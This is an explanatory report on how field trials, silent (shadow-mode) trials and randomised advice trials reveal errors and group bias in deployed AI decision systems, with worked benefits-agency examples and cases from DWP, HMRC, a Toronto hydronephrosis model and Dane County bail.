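# Field trials and expert review for finding errors and bias in deployed AI decision systems

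## What counts as an error or a bias, and why testing before use misses some

Artificial intelligence now makes or advises on decisions about individual people in diagnosis, bail, welfare, prescribing and hiring. A decision system is the software that produces a recommendation and the people who act on it. Developers usually test the software before release on stored cases with known answers, but this misses many errors because they arise only in use. To find them, agencies, auditors and researchers mainly run field trials, which are planned tests on real cases in the place where the system will work, or ask experts to review individual decisions and say which were wrong. Either way, they first need to settle what counts as a wrong decision and what would make a set of wrong decisions biased.

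### The table of correct and wrong decisions

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 1,000 applications a month from employees and 1,000 from self-employed people. Its software scores every application and flags the riskiest, and a caseworker investigates each flagged application before the agency pays. The software should flag applications that misstate income by enough to change the payment. Such mistakes occur in 100 of the employees' applications and 400 of those from self-employed people, whose income is irregular and harder to report.

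The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses similar tools. One is a machine learning model that picks out risky requests for advances, which are early payments to people newly claiming Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. A member of staff then approves or declines each request, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). By November 2026, the department was also testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department denied using AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

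Suppose somebody thoroughly checked all 2,000 of the invented agency's files. Each application would fall into one of four boxes in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, contains a mistake (true positive) | 60 | 240 |
| Flagged, in order (false positive) | 90 | 80 |
| Not flagged, contains a mistake (false negative) | 40 | 160 |
| Not flagged, in order (true negative) | 810 | 520 |
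| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The software misses 40% of the mistakes in each group. Four other measures show how the flags fall, and for these the groups differ.

| Measure | Calculation | Employees | Self-employed | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | everyone flagged ÷ whole group | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% | 320 ÷ 1,000 = 32% | Self-employed |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9% | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% | Employees |
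| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all applications in order | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 80 ÷ 600 = 13.3% | Self-employed |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% | 80 ÷ 320 = 25% | Employees |

All of these figures are correct, but they matter to different people. A self-employed applicant who filled in the form properly will care about the false positive rate. A caseworker opening a flagged file will care about the false discovery rate, which is the chance that the investigation is a waste of time. An agency that wants to spread needless investigations evenly would look at the false positive share. The share flagged does not separate right flags from wrong ones. The same conflict appeared in Amsterdam's welfare model, where Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives a higher false positive rate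 for non-Dutch applicants and a higher false discovery rate for Dutch ones.

The conflict does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the measures together within any one group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the proportion of the group that should be flagged, PPV is the proportion of flags that are right (one minus the false discovery rate), and FNR is the proportion of cases that should be flagged but that the software misses. For employees the equation gives 0.1/0.9 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.10, as in the table. If the agency adjusted the software until 60% of flags were right in both groups, without changing the miss rates, the false positive rate would fall to 4.4% for employees and rise to 26.7% for self-employed people. When p differs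 between groups and flags are equally reliable, imperfect software must have unequal false positive rates, unequal miss rates, or both. Chouldechova worked with data on COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

This matters less in practice if the equality can be approximate. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) found that many models can keep the gaps between groups within 5 percentage points even when the groups' underlying rates differ by as much as 20 points. In the invented agency, the underlying rates differ by 30 points.

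DWP compares groups on how often the model refers a request to staff and how often staff then refuse payment. In the year to March 2025, the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and the referrals were correct about equally often (a ratio of 0.97). The two groups' false discovery rates were therefore roughly equal. But the false positive share is the share of requests referred multiplied by the false discovery rate, so the share of requests wrongly referred must have been roughly 2.3 times as large for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. DWP judged the concern about discrimination minimal but still decided to retrain the model.

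### Output, decision and outcome

The table covers only the software's output. The agency's decision and the outcome for the applicant can each go wrong separately. If caseworkers read the bank statements of the 90 employees with false flags and clear 80 of them, there are 90 output errors but only 10 wrong decisions. All 90 may still have waited weeks for their money, and some of the 80 may have fallen behind on rent. A caseworker can also override a correct flag, that is, depart from the software's recommendation, and pay the applicant.

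The harm from an output error depends heavily on the procedure around it. Requests that the DWP model flagged and staff then approved were delayed by a median of one day. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used a harsher procedure in 2025 when it matched Child Benefit claims against travel records to find parents who had moved abroad. This was data matching, not machine learning, but a wrong match is the same kind of error as a wrong flag. HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and asked for proof of residence by letter, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

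*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that judging decisions by their outcomes is defensible only under strong assumptions, because outcomes also depend on events outside the decision-maker's control. A caseworker who approves an application on sound evidence has not decided badly merely because the applicant later turns out to have forged a payslip. To judge that decision, a reviewer needs to know what the caseworker could see at the time.

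When software and several people act in turn, it can be impossible to trace an unfair result to its source. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Analysts there chose search terms, commercial software returned matching profiles, the analysts drew up a shortlist, and employers chose whom to hire. A disparity could enter at any of these steps. The analysts didn't record their search terms or their reasons for leaving someone out, so nobody could inspect those steps afterwards.

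### Random error and bias

Suppose the invented agency's software misreads one scanned payslip in fifty, whoever sent it. These random errors hurt individuals, but over many cases they fall on every group in proportion. Suppose instead that the software treats any month without income as suspicious. That rule will repeatedly catch self-employed people, and the effect will not even out over more cases. HMRC's matching had a systematic fault like this. It flagged people as possibly non-resident if they flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and across the land border.

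A single wrong flag may not show whether it is part of a pattern. Comparing many cases can, but some differences between groups arise by chance. In the invented table, the false positive share is 9% for employees and 8% for self-employed people. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap that size, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. The 35-point gap in the false discovery rate is more than seven standard errors wide, so chance is not a serious explanation for it. DWP uses a 95% confidence interval to account for chance, and then calls a ratio between groups notable only if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

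Overall results can also hide a bias. In the Barcelona audit, overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but Galdón-Clavell found that women reached the shortlist for mid-salary jobs at 0.786 times the rate of men. The ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77.

### The reference standard and its weaknesses

The table is based on the assumption that somebody checked all 2,000 files and got every one right. Evaluators almost never have such a check, so they judge decisions against a reference standard, meaning the best available answer, and have to accept its defects.

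Outcomes may arrive late. The COMPAS data required two years of follow-up. HMRC's enquiries moved faster, but of the claims it eventually confirmed as eligible, it had settled only about 76% by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December. A count of false matches in mid-November would therefore have missed about a quarter of them.

Labels may copy past human decisions. The DWP model learns from the outcomes of past advance requests, according to the department's technical record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, and the department counts a referral as correct when staff refuse payment. If staff had for years refused one nationality too readily, the model could learn to flag that nationality too often, and fresh refusals would then seem to confirm its flags. The ratio of 0.97 for non-UK nationals cannot rule this out. DWP mixes flagged requests with control cases and does not tell staff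 that a model made the referral. This should keep the flag from swaying their decisions, but it does not correct any prejudice they already hold. Other labels stand in for something hard to measure. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of estimating people's need for health care from what their care cost.

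Experts also disagree. *Development of a machine learning model* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians differ widely in when they request an intensive care bed for a patient after surgery. One remedy is to have a panel agree on the answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors revise ten scenarios until all three agreed on the right course of action. This gives a clear standard, but it probably leaves out the less clear cases, on which competent doctors would continue to disagree.

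Investigators' errors distort a score even when they favour no group. Suppose software flags exactly the 100 employees' applications that contain a mistake, and investigators reach the wrong verdict at random in 5% of files. They will record 5 of the 100 as in order, and 45 of the 900 sound applications as mistaken. Measured against their verdicts, the perfect software will appear to have missed 45 of 140 mistakes, or about a third. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that random noise in the labels raises the measured error without necessarily meaning that the model performs worse. Noise that is heavier or more one-sided for one group can create or conceal a gap between groups.

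Selective labels are a gap in the evidence that arises when the decision itself determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and credits the term to the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. In the invented agency, nobody investigates unflagged applications, so the agency does not find the 200 missed mistakes and cannot calculate its false positive rate. To estimate that rate, it would also need to check a random sample of low-risk cases, as DWP does.

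### Why a good score on stored data does not settle the matter

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) that benchmarks, the standard tests developers run before release, are necessary but cannot by themselves predict performance in use, mainly because results depend on how people behave around the model. There are also more mundane reasons, starting with the cases.

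Developers often assemble stored data from past investigations, where mistakes are common. Suppose the invented software catches 60% of mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of sound applications. On 1,000 stored files, half of them containing a mistake, it produces 300 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 14%. On the 1,000 live applications from employees, where one in ten contains a mistake, it produces 60 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 60%.

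Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe a medical version. Software can look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test, but the correct answer is known only for patients who also had an expensive heart ultrasound. The disease is not equally common among those patients and everyone else, so a positive result may not be equally reliable for both groups. Cases also change over time, which is one form of drift. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that its system performed worse in a three-month live test on 884 clinical notes than on stored notes, and attributes the fall to changes in the mix of cases and in how staff wrote their notes.

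Inputs that are present in stored records may be missing when a system runs live. Hunter and colleagues built two models for a London hospital trust to forecast how many intensive care beds planned surgery would need. A simple model used routine clinical data, and a fuller one added the booking and preassessment forms. In stored records those forms were 85–95% complete, and at the largest site the fuller model had the smaller typical error, 0.98 beds against 1.10. In live use the forms were only 45–55% complete when the models ran, because staff had not finished entering the data, and the fuller model had the larger error, 1.37 beds against 1.28. The live test covered just three weeks and 710 operations, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

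The workflow can also change after a successful field trial, so that the trial's results no longer hold. HMRC piloted its travel matching in 2024. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that the parent still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. Moving the check may not explain the whole fall. The rollout also searched five years of travel records instead of one, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let parents confirm eligibility by telephone without documents. That decision changed the reference standard partway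 through the rollout.

Testing before use can also miss errors that arise from how people use a system. The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the ten scenarios directly. Members of the public using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who could use any other method they liked. Many left out important symptoms, and many did not take up a correct suggestion. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. But neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients predicted the gap, which is a problem for anyone relying on such tests today. Caseworkers may likewise react to flags in ways that tests on stored files can't show. Some may accept wrong flags out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation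 when the evidence should lead one to reject it. Others may stop reading flags after a run of false ones.

### The human feedback loop

In a human feedback loop, people observe a system on live cases, judge its decisions against a reference standard and diagnose the source of the errors. They report their findings to those who can change the system, and after whatever caused the errors has been changed, someone tests again. Diagnosis needs particular care because a bad label, a badly written letter and an overworked caseworker require different remedies.

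HMRC went through this cycle in about six months. Calls from parents rose during October 2025, and at the end of the month HMRC stopped opening enquiries and concentrated on the 23,794 cases it already had. An internal audit reported in December that the intervention had no single senior owner and that staff had made key decisions, including the one about the payroll check, without enough scrutiny. For the second rollout, from March 2026, HMRC restored a payroll check at the start, excluded Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland and gave parents a month to reply before it suspended anything. It also capped new cases at 50 a week at first, with extra quality checks and follow-up calls, so that any new fault would affect few families.

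A loop can fail at any step if records are missing. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, it had taken to reinstate payments, so it is hard to say how much the changes helped the families concerned. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what happens to candidates after it sends employers a shortlist, so it has no regular way to notice if employers keep rejecting the same group.

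## Silent trials: running the system on live cases without acting on it

Some faults appear only in use because they come from the live data, for example when the software runs before staff have finished a booking form. An organisation can look for these faults before the system affects anyone by running a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The software runs on live cases while staff decide them as usual, without seeing its output. Evaluators store the output and later compare it with the right answers. Hospitals have run many such trials, and Amsterdam tested its welfare model on live applications in a similar way, without consequences for the applicants.

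### Running the software out of sight

Evaluators begin by freezing the software version, because otherwise they may average results from two different systems. This is easy if the organisation holds its own copy of the model and harder if it rents a language model over the internet. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes how a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its public name, by revising its hidden instructions, the documents it draws on or the way the service routes requests. The study covered nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models, and found none that let outsiders verify that the model on sale is the one that was evaluated. A customer can at least rerun a fixed set of test cases every week and look for changed answers.

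Next, evaluators connect the software to live inputs. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe STEP, a reusable program for doing this in pathology. They installed it at three institutions to test a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation from images of tissue slides. At set intervals, STEP searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases and submits each slide to the model. Successive searches cover overlapping periods, so STEP gives every combination of slide and model version a unique key to stop the same version from processing a slide twice.

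STEP also logs failures such as missing slides, crashed computing jobs and late results. Evaluators need this log because leaving out the failures makes the system look better than it is. If a model returns results on time for 80% of slides and is right about 90% of those, it gives a correct and timely answer for only 72% of all slides.

Hiding the output can be awkward because the system that staff use all day is a convenient place to store it. Every morning at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, a model calculates the risk that each of that day's cardiology outpatients will die or need an unplanned admission within two years. According to *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, the scores go into the electronic patient record, where researchers can open them but clinicians are not supposed to act on them. The scores would leak if someone set a permission wrongly, or if a researcher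 with access also treated the patients. Nothing suggests that this has happened there. STEP has a dashboard and lets users look up results by case, so it needs protection against the same leaks.

Software can look better than it is if its output leaks to the people deciding the cases. Suppose the software at the invented benefits agency flags 150 applications from employees, 90 of which are sound. Caseworkers see the flags and wrongly refuse 15 of those 90 because of them. If the agency counts a refusal as proof that the flag was right, the false discovery rate will appear to be 50% (75 of 150) instead of 60%. Whoever supplies the reference standard should therefore not see the output either, at least until they have recorded their own verdict.

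### Finding the right answers and setting a pass mark

How long a silent trial takes depends largely on how soon the actual outcomes are known. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, tested a model that predicts at admission how long a heart patient will stay. The actual length of stay is known when the child goes home, so the hospital could score the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months, as *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports.

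When no later outcome shows whether the system was right, experts have to label the cases. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* tested a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, and human reviewers labeled the 884 live notes in the test. The system agreed with them in 87% of notes on whether the clinician blamed the treatment, but in only 62% on the severity of the side effects, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

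Nobody at the benefits agency investigates an application because of a hidden flag, so the agency would have to pay for extra checks. Suppose it checks all 150 flagged applications from employees in one month and a random fifth of the 850 unflagged ones. It can expect to find 8 mistakes among those 170 unflagged files. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 40 missed mistakes, which is 40% of the estimated total in all 1,000 applications. Because 8 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 21% to 52%. If the agency had decided beforehand to reject any software that misses more than half the mistakes in either group, one month of checking would not be enough to decide whether to reject this one. Six months of the same checking would narrow the interval to about 33–45%.

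The agency should choose that limit before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one the software meets. It also needs limits for things other than accuracy. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends using the silent stage to measure missing inputs, drift, delays and alert frequency. The invented software flags 470 applications a month. If caseworkers can investigate only 300, the agency must raise the threshold for a flag, and every error rate in the table will change.

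*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* adds calibration, meaning that a predicted risk matches how often the event happens. Of 200 applications that the software scores at 30% risk, about 60 should contain a mistake. If only 30 do, the score is twice the true risk, even if the software ranks applications in the right order.

### The hydronephrosis trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the clearest accounts of a silent trial catching a serious fault. The trial, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, but doctors follow them with repeated ultrasounds and sometimes invasive tests. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys were obstructed, and the researchers judged its predictions by whether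 the child eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions while the clinical team treated the children without seeing those predictions. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so random guessing would score 0.50. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

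| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images held back from training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side added and the image format corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

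The model flagged all 523 kidney scans from new patients, so it met the team's only target, a sensitivity of 90%, even though it was useless. A minimum specificity target alone would have exposed the problem.

The team considered several possible causes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the image file format. The training images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Cropping and adjusting the new images the same way as the old ones did not solve the problem, but converting them to JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85.

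The team had used the same scans to find the fault, so that figure is not an independent test. They therefore retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial, on 711 scans from 202 children. The AUROC of 0.91 is good evidence that the repair worked, but most of the flags would still have been wrong. At the reported rates, the model would have flagged about 73 obstructed kidneys and 293 unobstructed ones, a false discovery rate of 80%. That rate might be acceptable if a flag only prompts a doctor to look again, but a flag would be a poor reason to operate.

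A silent trial long enough to test a model overall can easily be too short to test it for a small group. Kwong and colleagues report sensitivity above 90% for both sexes, each side of the body and each make of ultrasound machine, and conclude that this supports the model's safety, but some of their results by group rest on very few scans. The second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model flagged all six, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, even if each scan came from a different girl. For children with swelling in both kidneys, the reported sensitivity of 100% is based on a single obstructed scan. The paper also reports specificity above 50% in every group, although its table gives 48% for swelling on the left.

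The model is old, and newer ones may handle a change of file format better. Evaluators should still run the whole chain of equipment and software, since nobody would have found this fault by studying the model alone.

### Choosing which chest X-rays to read first

A silent trial can also help an organisation configure a system it has already decided to use. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product in shadow mode at seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The product looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray, none of which is simply "cancer", so each hospital must decide in advance which findings will move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist.

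The supplier and senior clinicians first picked 41 findings that might deserve priority, in addition to the critical findings that always would. The researchers then counted how often each of the 41 appeared in stored X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer and in 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024. Radiologists, radiographers and chest physicians used the counts to cut the list to 32.

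| Findings that give priority | Known cancers prioritised, of 1,282 | Live X-rays prioritised, of 13,802 |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 1,247 (97.3%) | 5,234 (37.9%) |
| The 18 that were more than five times as common in the cancer set | 1,164 (90.8%) | 1,490 (10.8%) |
| The 32 that clinicians chose | 1,229 (95.9%) | 2,987 (21.6%) |

Compared with the original 41, the final list no longer prioritises 18 of the known cancers, but it removes over 2,200 X-rays from the priority queue in two months. The clinicians' judgement mattered because the counts could be misleading. For example, curved spines and thinning bones were also more common in the cancer set, but the researchers attributed this to age because those patients were about 12 years older on average.

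The shadow run's most solid result is the volume of alerts, which it measured directly. The accuracy figures are less solid. Two months is too short to learn who had cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1% of the live X-rays showed it. That assumption gives the final list a specificity of 79.1%, which changes little if the true rate is 0.5% or 2%. The sensitivity comes entirely from the stored set, which included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported something abnormal. The sensitivity figure therefore cannot show whether the software would catch cancers that radiologists overlook.

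Bramley and colleagues also report that 99.95% of the X-rays left in the ordinary queue would be free of detectable cancer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at a cancer rate of 1%, 99% of all X-rays would be free of it anyway. The researchers, some of whom are affiliated with the supplier, describe the results as calibration because they chose the list and measured its performance on the same images.

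### What a silent trial leaves unknown

Because nobody acts on the software's output during a silent trial, the trial cannot show how often staff would accept wrong flags or ignore right ones, or how much longer people would wait for payments. The benefits agency could learn that its software would wrongly flag 90 employees a month, but not how many of those employees caseworkers would clear. In Manchester, moving some X-rays up the queue must move others down, and the silent trial could not measure how that delay would affect patients with other illnesses.

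Asking people about a tool in advance helps only a little. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families, and 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the rest feared that it would replace contact with the doctor, a concern the team could address when explaining the tool. But opinions about a tool nobody has used yet are weak evidence of how people will behave when it disagrees with them. To learn that, evaluators have to show the output to some decision-makers and compare them with others who don't see it, preferably assigning them to the two groups at random.

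Published silent trials often measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The included studies covered 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues. The vast majority reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the software's output against what was clinically true at the hospital, and how thoroughly they did so varied greatly. The review also found relatively little discussion of how people would use the software or of involving those it would affect.

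Bias also gets too little attention, according to McCradden, London and colleagues (2025). *Artificial Intelligence, in context* lists local fairness checks among the things that silent trials could do but often don't. There is also little evidence from later stages. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) looked for peer-reviewed studies of how medical AI performs after development. They included only 18, few of which monitored systems in live use.

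One reason for the unevenness is that health care has no formal guidelines for silent trials (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). An international group, Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), is preparing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, worked on the hydronephrosis trial and wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial at the Toronto hospital the "algorithm graveyard" because so many models fail there.

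The group plans to set its standards by international consensus and to extend silent trials beyond accuracy to matters such as workflow, law, cost and whether patients accept the tool. As of early December 2026, the guidance did not appear to have been published, so hospitals still have to set their own criteria for passing a trial.

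## Randomising whether decision-makers see the AI's advice

Evaluators can test whether seeing the software's output improves people's decisions by having the software score every case but showing the score to the decision-maker in a random half of them. People still make all the decisions, so this works even where the law does not allow software to decide. Researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, on a risk score for bail hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate from such a trial whether the advice makes decisions more accurate, even though many of the errors are unobservable.

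### Why courts cannot count their own errors

Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the person can go home until trial. In a simplified version of bail, the judge either releases or detains the person. The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime (a missed risk) or by detaining someone who would not have committed one (a needless detention). Court records show the missed risks but not the needless detentions, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released.

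This is the selective labels problem, and it makes harsh decisions look good. The record of a judge who detained everybody would show no missed risks and none of the needless detentions.

One possible solution is to find released people with the same age, charge and criminal record as the detained ones, and assume that the detained people would have behaved the same way if released. This fails if judges respond to things missing from the data. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, gives remorse and gang tattoos as examples. If a judge releases the more remorseful of two people with identical records, that person's behaviour is a poor guide to what the other would have done.

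Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a method that uses differences in leniency between judges. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the behaviour of people released by a lenient judge to estimate how similar people detained by a strict judge would have behaved. But this method provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges detain, so researchers have to make assumptions about them.

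### The design and its assumptions

In a randomised trial of advice, the software scores every case, and researchers randomly select the cases in which the judge sees the score. They record every decision and follow released people for a fixed period.

Apart from chance variation, random assignment makes the arms alike even in ways that nobody records, including the share of people who would offend if released. Every type of case must also have some chance of entering either arm. If a court always showed the score in domestic violence cases, the trial could not measure the effect of the advice in those cases.

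The calculation also requires that the advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. Suppose a judge tells a defendant that a computer rated them as dangerous, and the defendant is alarmed enough to behave better after release. Offending would then fall in the advice arm even if the advice had not changed whom the judge released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore assume that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score.

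Finally, the advice in one case must not affect the decision in another. A judge who has seen many scores may start to imitate them in cases without one, which would make the arms look too similar. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses only each person's first arrest in the study period to make this assumption more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the method of assigning cases could change judges' responses, and therefore the estimated effect.

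### How the unknown number cancels

Suppose a court runs the trial with 1,000 cases in each arm.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 700 |
| Released and offended (missed risks) | 150 | 120 |
| Released and did not offend | 600 | 580 |
| Detained | 250 | 300 |
| Detained but would not have offended (needless detentions) | unknown | unknown |

Missed risks fall by 3 percentage points, from 15% of cases to 12%. To compare needless detentions, let N be the number of people in an arm who would not offend if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from chance differences. Without advice, judges released 600 of these people and detained N − 600. With advice, they released 580 and detained N − 580. The difference is 20 whatever N is, so needless detentions rise by 2 points and total error falls by 1 point.

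The total number of errors in each arm remains unknown because it depends on how many of the 250 people detained without advice would not have offended, which could be anywhere from none to all.

| Needless detentions without advice | Total errors without advice | Total errors with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 + 0 = 150 | 120 + 20 = 140 | −10 |
| 100 | 150 + 100 = 250 | 120 + 120 = 240 | −10 |
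| 250 | 150 + 250 = 400 | 120 + 270 = 390 | −10 |

The court can estimate how much the advice changes its judges' error rate, even though it cannot tell whether that rate is 15% or 40%.

Adding the two errors together treats them as equally bad, and many people would disagree. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a needless detention a weight relative to a missed risk. In simpler notation, their result is:

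change in weighted error = (m₁ − m₀) + w × (r₀ − r₁)

Here m is the share of cases in which the judge released someone who offended, r is the share in which the judge released someone who did not offend, and w is the weight. The subscript 1 marks the arm with advice and 0 marks the arm without it. The court can observe everything in the formula except w, which is a value judgement.

| Weight of a needless detention (missed risk = 1) | Change in weighted error, in points |
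|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| 1.5 | −3 + 3 = 0 |
| 2 | −3 + 4 = +1 |

With the AI's advice, judges detained 50 more people, which prevented 30 missed risks but caused 20 needless detentions. If we count a needless detention as twice as bad as a missed risk, the advice made decisions worse.

The method measures changes in some error rates more precisely than in others. The false positive share of the judges' decisions, which is needless detentions as a share of everyone in the arm, rises by exactly 2 points. The false positive rate is needless detentions divided by N, which lies between 600 and 850 here, so it rises by 2.4 to 3.3 points. The false discovery rate, which is the share of detentions that are needless, could rise, fall or stay the same. If 100 of the 250 detentions without advice were needless, the rate is 40% in both arms. If none were, it rises from 0%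 to 6.7%, and if all were, it falls from 100% to 90%.

The trial is also too small to detect such a modest improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the change in total error runs from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 5.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 1 point, the court would need about 81,000 cases in each arm.

The same subtraction works when the opposite kind of error can't be counted, as at the invented benefits agency, which can count its needless investigations but not the mistakes it misses. Suppose the agency hides the AI's flags for a random half of applications, and caseworkers find 40 mistakes per 1,000 applications when the flags are hidden and 60 when they are shown. Both halves should contain the same number of mistakes, so the flags reduce the number missed by 20 per 1,000.

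### Judging the software on its own

An organisation may also want to know whether the software would do better on its own. The trial has no arm in which the software decides, so nobody observes what would happen to people whom the software would release but judges detain. These unknowns no longer all cancel out when the software's decisions are compared with the judges', so the trial gives a range instead of a single estimate.

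Suppose that, in the arm without advice, the software would have detained 130 of the 750 people whom judges released, and that 40 of those 130 offended. Following the software would have avoided 40 mistaken releases but added 90 needless detentions, a net increase of 50 errors. Suppose it would also have released 60 of the people whom judges detained. Releasing them would have added 60 errors if all of them would have offended, and removed 60 if none would have. The software alone would therefore have made somewhere between 10 fewer errors and 110 more than the judges. People whom both would detain do not affect the comparison, since the judges and the software would make the same errors about them.

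The range is narrow when judges rarely detain people whom the software would release. Data from cases where judges saw the advice can narrow it further, because judges may release some of these people whom they would otherwise have detained, and researchers can then observe how they behave. Researchers can apply the same method to software that was not in the trial if they can calculate what it would have recommended in each case.

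### The trial in Dane County

The tool in Dane County was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a released person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, according to Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. A separate formula combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation. The PSA is much simpler than a modern machine learning model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say its weights appear to come from a standard statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

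Court commissioners, whom most of the studies call judges, hold the county's first hearings. They can depart from the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. They mainly choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no payment. The trial measures needless cash bail rather than needless detention, because some people pay the cash and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons.

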